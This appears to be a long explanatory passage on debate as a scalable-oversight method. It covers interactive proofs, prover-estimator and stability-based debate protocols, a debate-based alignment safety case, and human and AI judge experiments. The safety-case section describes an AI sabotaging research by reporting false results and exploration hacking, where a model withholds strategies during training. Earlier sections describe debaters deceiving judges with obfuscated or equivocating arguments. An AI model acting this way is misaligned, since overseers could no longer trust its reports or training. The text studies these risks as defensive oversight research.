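With new tosses each time, a wrong product passes ten rounds with probability at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024.

A protocol is complete if true claims usually pass when defended honestly, and sound if false claims rarely pass. Freivalds' test is perfectly complete because every correct product passes. Its soundness error, the chance that a false claim passes, is at most 1/1024 after ten rounds.

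The verifier can work out these figures without knowing the product or having any record of past results, so the first premise of the argument against validation is false for this test. She relies only on her coin and her arithmetic, and she can check both on other problems. Similar reasoning lets people test computer programs without knowing the right outputs. But the test works because multiplication is exactly defined, which isn't true of many of the questions people want to debate.

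### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal for debate with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a debater can show it evidence, it can also handle NP, the questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Each further reply from the other side widens the range of questions the judge can decide. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question and the debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

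Their example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half contains a lie:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
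| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 isn't | 9 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up, notices that 9 is 3 × 3, and decides for Bob. For the primes up to a million, the debate would take about twenty rounds. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false half to choose.

The debaters do almost all of the work. Alice must know the total, and Bob must know the correct count for each half to choose the false one. No computer could do this for numbers with hundreds of digits. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only".

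### Errors that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making a false case whose error neither side can find with a reasonable amount of computation. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had turned up in experiments with debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a number *x* that is the product of two large primes.

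Suppose that each of these primes has 300 digits. A quick test shows that *x* isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them, which is why a widely used encryption system is secure. Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one, so he has to guess. Alice divides the range he picks into ten again, and after about 300 rounds only one number is left for the judge to check. That number almost certainly doesn't divide *x*, so Alice wins.

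The judge answered her question correctly, Bob was honest and as capable as Alice, and both debaters knew that Alice's conclusion was false. The verdict was still wrong because this argument is easy to construct and the mistake in it is practically impossible to find. The judge could have run the quick test herself in this case, but she may not have one for other questions. Bob might know from long experience that a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument for it goes wrong.

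### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a human could check. Bob then points to one step, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can't use her trick with the factors here, because she would have to list more numbers than anyone could write down.

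Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a plan to collect the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws and analyse the rest. She records her reasons for each decision. If Bob objects that she was wrong to leave out a study, the judge has to look at only that study.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In the simplest version, where everyone would give the same answer to each small question, the honest debater always wins.

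People often disagree, so another version has Alice predict what share of them would call the study flawed. If she says three quarters, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice loses if their answers are too far from her prediction. Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most *e*, the probability of the final result changes by at most *K* × *e*. The number of human answers required is proportional to *K*², so the method saves the most work when *K* stays small even for long arguments. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires millions of human answers about the disputed step. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result increases that probability.

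Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote out this theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions are true of real people.

The method's main limitation is that a human must be able to check the whole argument in principle, even if nobody ever does. For software, this would mean explaining every piece of the code in detail. An AI system may reach correct conclusions through calculations that nobody could break down into steps a human could check.

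### Putting probabilities on the parts

In the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, again divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now says how probable each one is instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward that depends on the size of his error. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a human to judge.

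In the factoring example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't tell which range contains the factor either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for that claim is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range in the same way, his error in the next round is likely to be about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake.

But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps that are all correct, he can express a slight doubt about each one and make the whole conclusion look doubtful. His individual errors would be too small for Alice to profit from. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. A low ρ means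 that scattered errors do little damage:

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies find that a drug works, because 66 do | 17 of the 66 | about 4 |
| Most of 99 studies find that a drug works, because 50 do | any one of the 50 | 50 |
| A conclusion follows from 100 steps, all of them necessary | any one of the 100 | 100 |

An honest Alice can expect a positive reward whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. The rewards grow from round to round, so she recovers her earlier losses when Bob's estimates finally conflict with each other or with the human's answer. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable, and it takes not much more computing power than hers. So a true claim with no stable argument may be rejected, but instability doesn't help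 false claims pass.

However, Bob's extra work increases steeply with the number of subclaims. The theorem's upper limit on that work includes a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so the limit is useful only when Alice divides each claim into a few parts. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Debaters who maximize their reward will answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

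Finding this Bob is the hardest part for a laboratory without an answer key. The proof constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the truth and correcting them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure "cannot be run", because obtaining the truth would take an impossible amount of computing. They have shown that a good enough Bob exists, but the laboratory still has to train one some other way.

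They suggest that developers can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/256. A good enough Bob would limit an Alice who is right half the time to about 1/512. But the reward is informative only if Bob is this good, since a dishonest Alice could also do well against a weak Bob.

People still have to check a proof, even if they may not need known answers to check it against. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main result was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

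### Drawing the part to check at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove several of these limitations. Their protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the subclaims would overturn her answer. If ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately.
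3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, giving a higher chance to those that matter more, and they debate it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the small claim that remains.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of drawing one of them. Whenever he draws a false subclaim, the same reasoning applies at the next level. If his chance of drawing a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each level, a debate with *d* levels exposes a wrong original answer with probability at least (1/ρ)^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64. Over 300 debates, the chance of exposing Alice at least once is over 99%, whereas examining every small claim would mean judging nearly a million.

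Bob doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true, and neither does anyone constructing him, because the protocol specifies exactly what he should calculate. Alice has to know all the answers and find a stable way to divide the question. If she does, she always wins by being honest. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does.

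The stability requirement still applies. In the factoring example, Alice needs all ten claims to be true, so ρ is 10 and she loses at once if the limit is 4. But an honest software company would lose the same way if it argued that its program is secure because each of 1,000 functions is free of flaws. It could ask for a limit of 1,000, but then exposing a single bad function would take on the order of 1,000 debates, which would save no work over checking every function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that programmers could supply overlapping tests, so that no single mistake decides the matter, and that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims.

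Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Bob and the judge together need at least roughly ρ^*d* human answers, including those that Bob predicts for himself. The black box also rules out the classic method for a single prover to convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, because that method needs an exact description of the calculation. But a second debater is sometimes unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs proofs with a single prover for calculations that consult a black box. According to Li and colleagues, these work if, for example, errors in a small fraction of the answers would not change the result.

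### When human answers define what is correct

The results for debaters with limited computing power all rely on an oracle, a theoretical device that answers a small question in a single step. The oracle stands for human judgement, and the proofs treat its answers as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce the idea with legal contracts, where correctness "is defined by human judgement". This is reasonable for a contract, since the meaning of a clause depends on how people, and ultimately a court, would read it, but whether a drug is safe doesn't depend on what reviewers think.

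In the prime number example, the correct total is 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the judge thinks 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13, and is right about every other number. If Alice truthfully says 25, Bob can keep challenging the range that contains 91 until the judge has to rule on that number, and Alice loses. If Alice says 26, she can defend her answer. The judge is right about 99% of the small questions, but the debate still leads to the wrong total every time. If we define correct answers by the judge's own judgements, 26 is the correct total and the procedure has worked perfectly.

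The proofs therefore show that debate can reproduce what people would conclude if they had time to judge every small question, but not that those judgements would be true. Stability helps with occasional errors, since misjudging three of the 99 drug studies would not change a majority of 66. But it wouldn't help if the reviewers had never learned to recognise a statistical mistake that most of the studies make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let human answers vary at random, but leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

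Debaters may also look for questions that people get wrong. In the prime-number debate, Bob leads the judge to 91. The random draw in Li and colleagues' protocol makes this harder for him, but Alice still decides how to divide the claim, and she may divide it into small questions on which people tend to agree with her.

Even so, the proofs could make debate easier to validate. A laboratory could test people on small questions with known answers, then use the theorem to infer whether debate works on very hard ones. But the test questions would have to resemble those that skilled debaters put to a judge. Early evidence also gives little reason to assume that people judge single steps reliably. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments,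 but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

These proofs also assume a narrower gap in ability between judge and debaters than the real one. The judge can do less computing than the debaters, but she never misunderstands the small question she has to decide. A real judge may not know enough chemistry to say whether one step of a synthesis would work. Dividing an argument into steps gives her less to read, but doesn't necessarily make any step less technical.

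### A human checker who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a claim is true or false whatever the human thinks of it, and that the human may carry out a check incorrectly. In their model, a single AI system makes a claim, and the human asks for details and checks them one at a time. She accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails or she runs out of time.

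For example, an AI system produces a conference timetable and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and uses her records to check whether the timetable meets it. If there are 50 requirements and the timetable breaks at least one, her check has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding a problem. The AI system can't lower this chance, because it can't influence the random choice or her records.

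Zhang and colleagues need two figures for each check: an upper limit on how often it would pass a false claim even if the person made no mistakes, and another on how often she does make one. From these they derive a maximum probability of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the AI system uses, and a minimum probability of accepting a true one. The two pull in opposite directions. Suppose that someone carries out Freivalds' test by hand, and has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake in each round:

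| Rounds | Chance that a wrong product passes all of them | Chance that a correct product passes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 55% | at least 95% |
| 5 | at most 5% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.3% | at least 60% |

More rounds make the judge less likely to accept a wrong matrix product, but they also give her more chances to reject a correct one. Even so, several small checks can be better than one large check. In an example with assumed figures for how demanding each task is, Zhang and colleagues find that five random checks of a matrix product meet their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not.

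Zhang and colleagues leave the two figures to be worked out for each application. With the timetable, the first follows from the random choice, and the organiser can estimate the second by practising on timetables with known conflicts. Either figure is much harder to find for a check such as "Does this experiment support its conclusion?" We would need examples with known answers, and the person's error rate on them might not hold when a capable AI system chooses how to present the details. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second AI system in place of the human, so they don't provide an estimate of human error.

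This model requires a developer to state an error rate, whereas the debate proofs hide human mistakes in the definition of a correct answer. The developer can expect to be asked where that rate came from.

### From the proofs to a safety case

A theorem covers only part of what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the rest as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They ask how a company could show that a somewhat superhuman AI system it uses internally for AI research won't sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. In their scenario, the company trains the system by debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

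Their argument has four main claims. None of them has a complete proof, but proofs or tests could support parts of each:

| Claim | What a proof or calculation could show | What tests or expert analysis could show | Does it rest on good human input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. After training, neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. | Debaters that play this well exist and need a realistic amount of computing. | Further training brings little improvement. | Not directly, but playing well is useful only if judges reward correct answers. |
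| 2. A system that plays this well is rarely wrong. | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a much more expensive process. | People judge trial debates correctly in fields with known answers. | Yes. |
| 3. It remains rarely wrong in use. | Little. | The company has set up the continued training properly. | Yes, because the training uses the same kind of judgements. |
| 4. The few remaining errors can't cause serious harm. | The system is unlikely to make enough errors for sabotage. | Experts can estimate how many harmful actions sabotage would take. | Yes, through the error rate. |

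The first claim has a large gap, because a system might deliberately avoid some good strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking. For example, the system might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

The second claim deals with the many system answers that the company can't check. Buhl and colleagues propose comparing debate with an imaginary process called M, which would construct every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on each line of debate. M would take far too much computation to run, but a proof could show that debate gives almost the same answers. The company would then have to argue that M's answers are true, which Buhl and colleagues call a hypothesis.

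One reason to doubt M is that a false argument can consist of steps that each look acceptable. A debater might use "safe" to mean "safe for healthy adults" in one subclaim and "safe for everyone" in another. A judge who sees each step separately could approve both without noticing the change. Cross-examination can expose such tricks by letting the other side question separate copies of a debater to see whether their answers agree, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. M also depends on stability, but Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of it blank.

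The other requirement is good human input, meaning that people judge the small questions without much systematic error. Since the company would mostly use an AI model to imitate human judges, it would also have to show that the imitation is accurate. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not mistakes that many people share. They suggest holding trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but say the results may not carry over to other fields. In those fields, the company could look for known biases and check whether the judgements seem roughly reasonable, but it might miss biases that nobody has recognised. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and don't think current techniques can support a strong argument for it.

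*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system after developing it. Buhl and colleagues plan for continued training, but that training relies on the same kind of human judgements as the original training. If the judges share a mistaken belief, the company could keep training the system to agree with them. The company would need evidence from outside the debates, such as a failed attempt to replicate an experiment, to discover the mistake and revise its safety case.

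## Experiments on AI debate scored against known answers

A company can check its debates against outside evidence by holding some of them on questions with known answers. Experimenters hide the answer key from the judge and count how many of her verdicts match it. They repeat the test with a consultant in place of the two debaters, and again with no help. If the judge scores higher after debates, the debates have helped her.

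Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a small test of AI debate that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018. Two AI models could see a picture of the digit 5. One claimed it was a 5 and the other claimed it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model acting as judge. After six rounds, the judge named the right digit 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels.

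The judge's main handicap was that it couldn't see the picture. Most of the experiments that followed also created a capability gap by hiding information from the judge, which is easy to arrange but may not be a good model of supervising a more intelligent system.

### Judges who could not read the story

The early experiments with human judges used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to pick out supporting quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who had only 90 seconds with the story. They did better with the quotations, but adding the arguments did not help them further.

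The team then added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be chance. In both experiments, the judges could search the story themselves but could not question the writers.

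Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judges altogether. Their debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations that software had certified as genuine. The judge could put questions to both sides and decide when to stop. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test with AI debaters and both kinds of judge:

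| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The second row shows no benefit from debate, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. An opponent helps most when the consultant would otherwise mislead the judge. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

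Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive, and less accurate as the consultants did. (Training debaters to win also helped judges, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).)

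All these results depend on certified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. The experiments therefore tested debate combined with a source of evidence that neither debater could fake. A hospital or a software company could sometimes provide similar evidence, such as laboratory results or a log of what a program did, but many arguments are about how to interpret the evidence.

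### Judges who see everything but understand less

Irving told Quanta Magazine that researchers need to ask in what way the debaters are better than the judge. In the story experiments, the debaters' only advantage was information the judge lacked, and she could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. Someone supervising an AI mathematician, however, might have the whole proof and still be unable to follow it.

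Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two kinds of gap. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

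When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than with no help. But all four did best when they simply read the article. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

- **Gemma 7B** did worse after debates than when it answered alone.
- **GPT-3.5** did better.
- **Gemini Pro 1.0** showed no clear difference.
- **Gemini Pro 1.5**, judging copies of itself, did worse.

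Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything from the debates. We can learn little about oversight from the last judge, because it was as capable as the debaters. Debate gave the other two judges little or no benefit over answering alone.

Debate always led to more accuracy in this study only when compared with consultancy, so Quanta Magazine's report that it "always led to more accuracy" is too broad. Consultancy is easy to beat because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time, even on questions she could have answered herself. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without teaching the judge anything.

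To make the comparison fairer, Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges found consultants about equally convincing whether this answer was right or wrong. In debates, where the answer had an opponent, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. If the system is usually right, these two effects can cancel out in the overall score. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding false answers might still prefer debate.

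### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge from whom no information is hidden. In their version of debate, one copy of a model solves a problem and defends its solution, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model acts as judge. It sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy is the same but without the critic. It doesn't have its usual handicap here, because no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

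They used 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and a puzzle solution if it exactly matches a grid hidden from the solver.

Plain accuracy would have been a misleading score. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 75% accurate but has caught no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, the average of one score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. The first score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right and *R* is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. The second is calculated the same way for incorrect solutions. The judge who approves all 100 solutions scores 0.86 and 0, so her macro-F1 is 0.43.

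| Problems | Debater, with share it solves alone | Judge, with share it solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
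| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the experimenters gave the judge simpler instructions, but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed.

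The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain why debate helped some pairs and not others. Among the programming pairs, debate helped with a gap of 8.5 points and failed with one of 13.2. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, including the two in the pairs where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough to make debate work.

According to Elasky and colleagues, success depended on whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The critic clearly could in the successful pairings. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the critic in the weaker Qwen pairing was better by only 0.7 points.

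The judge also had to check what the critic said. Suppose the critic claims that a program crashes when it receives an empty list. The judge can work through the program with an empty list, or it can just note that the critic has reported a crash. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking:

| Judge | Checked for itself, no critic | Checked for itself, with a critic |
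|---|---|---|
| The three that debate helped | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The two judges that gained nothing did less of their own checking once a critic arrived. Their critics also knew no more than they did, so continuing to check might not have helped. In the other three pairings, the judge kept checking and the critic knew more. Because these two conditions always held or failed together, we can't tell from the experiment whether either would be enough without the other. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate these conditions from the models' general ability.

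Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. This is some evidence against the picture in "AI safety via debate", where a long exchange gradually brings out the decisive consideration. But longer exchanges may matter for harder questions, or for training the debaters, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

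The successful judges' scores were within three points of their critics' own scores, so a developer could have done about as well by relying on the critic alone. That is a problem for oversight, because the judge is supposed to protect us when the critic can't be trusted, and nobody in this experiment told a critic to deceive. The results show that a weaker model can use a better-informed critic's objections, but not that it could resist false ones.

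Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic and the judge before relying on debate. A developer could read the judge's reasoning to see whether it checks the critic's claims, without an answer key. But the developer has to know which solutions are correct to find out whether the critic is the better classifier.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Judges in the story experiments started with no opinion about the invented events, but real judges often have opinions, some of them false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct false opinions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

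They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true claim is that the government restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it was still doing exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the false claim.

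Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The human part of the study had 507 participants, about half of whom began with the correct general belief about their topic. Each person chose between the two claims, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and then chose again. For one group, the final question was about a related pair of claims, to test whether people could apply what they had learned to it.

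| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | no |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | yes |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | yes |

The first row is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. People gave 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 answers had been coin tosses, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven. A debate that confused people into guessing would also have moved them from 41% towards 50%. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its score. The final difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

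Some participants read a debate and then discussed it in a small group. Adding the choices they made before the discussion gives a larger sample, in which 61.3% of judges were right after reading a debate. That result is hard to attribute to chance. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right more often, 74% of the time.

The title is too sweeping for the AI judges. Most of the commercial models already had the right answers before the debates, which left little to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debates, a drop that may be due to chance, but it was still far more accurate than the people. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The clearest failure was Gemma-3-4B, a small model whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

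Carro and colleagues also gave the models general beliefs in the prompt, half of them false. Debate then raised the scores of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt told each model to answer from its assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction, so the results are a poor guide to how models revise beliefs of their own.

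### Panels of judges

The voting figures for people fit Condorcet's jury theorem, but Carro and colleagues obtained them by combining individual answers they had already collected, so they didn't test voting separately.

Talking things over added nothing. Groups of two to four people, with a neutral coordinator, discussed the debate they had read for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This is a small test of deliberation scored against known answers, and it gives no support to the idea that discussion improves on a vote. (The members had all read the same transcript, however, whereas the jurors in *12 Angry Men* each knew something the others didn't.)

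Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, a copy in the minority with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy in the minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one only 17.7% of the time. The copies seem to have followed the majority rather than the better argument.

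Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Carro and colleagues had also given these judges different personalities, so we don't know which kind of variety helped. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any voting or discussion rule they compared. We would expect this if the judges make the same mistakes, as copies of one model usually do.

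### What these scores establish

In the QuALITY experiments, the answers came from people who had read the story, and in the programming experiment they came from running the programs. Neither source depended on how a debate turned out, so these records are not circular in the way Roxanne's was when she checked her fuel gauge against its own readings. They could also have counted against debate, and several did. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit, Kenton and colleagues found judges who did worse, and Elasky and colleagues found two pairings that gained nothing.

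The experiments therefore give ordinary evidence of reliability, but only for particular judges, debaters and questions. For example, people who judged GPT-4-Turbo's debates about science-fiction stories with certified quotations were right 88% of the time. We can't assume the same figure for a different judge, since replacing one pair of models with another eliminated the benefit in the programming experiment.

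The 84% in Michael and colleagues' study is also subject to sampling error. It comes from 154 debates, so the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower. The uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because several debates were about the same story and are not fully independent.

The researchers already knew the answers to these questions, so they could check whether debate led to the right ones. It is harder to judge how far the results carry over to other questions, partly because of which questions were chosen. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the answers in such tests were clearly right or wrong, whereas many real questions are less clear.

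Khan and colleagues deliberately used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This makes the answer key more trustworthy but excludes arguable questions, which may be the ones people most want to hear debated.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even when questions are carefully selected, the answer marked as correct can be disputable or wrong. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, to rate that answer. The debaters called it completely arguable 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong another 3% of the time. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that an ideal judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. Of the human debates in which the verdict differed from the key, 13% involved a question with a false assumption or a plainly wrong answer marked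 as correct.

The judges had instructions to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. Their scores therefore show how often they agreed with the answer key, which reflects accuracy only to the extent that the key is right. If the writer had marked a wrong answer, a judge could get credit for guessing that mistake but not for choosing the right answer.

Random mistakes in the answer key make debate's advantage look smaller, but they can't create one. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the key is wrong on a share *e* of questions, and its mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the judge's true accuracy is *a*, her measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, where the second term covers questions that both she and the key get wrong. With *a* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, she scores 0.86. The measured difference between two procedures is the true difference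 multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so with the same *e*, a real advantage of 10 points for debate would look like 9.

The share of faulty questions can be much larger than 5%, though. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, addressing errors in 42% of them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The auditors examined 138 tasks that AI models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

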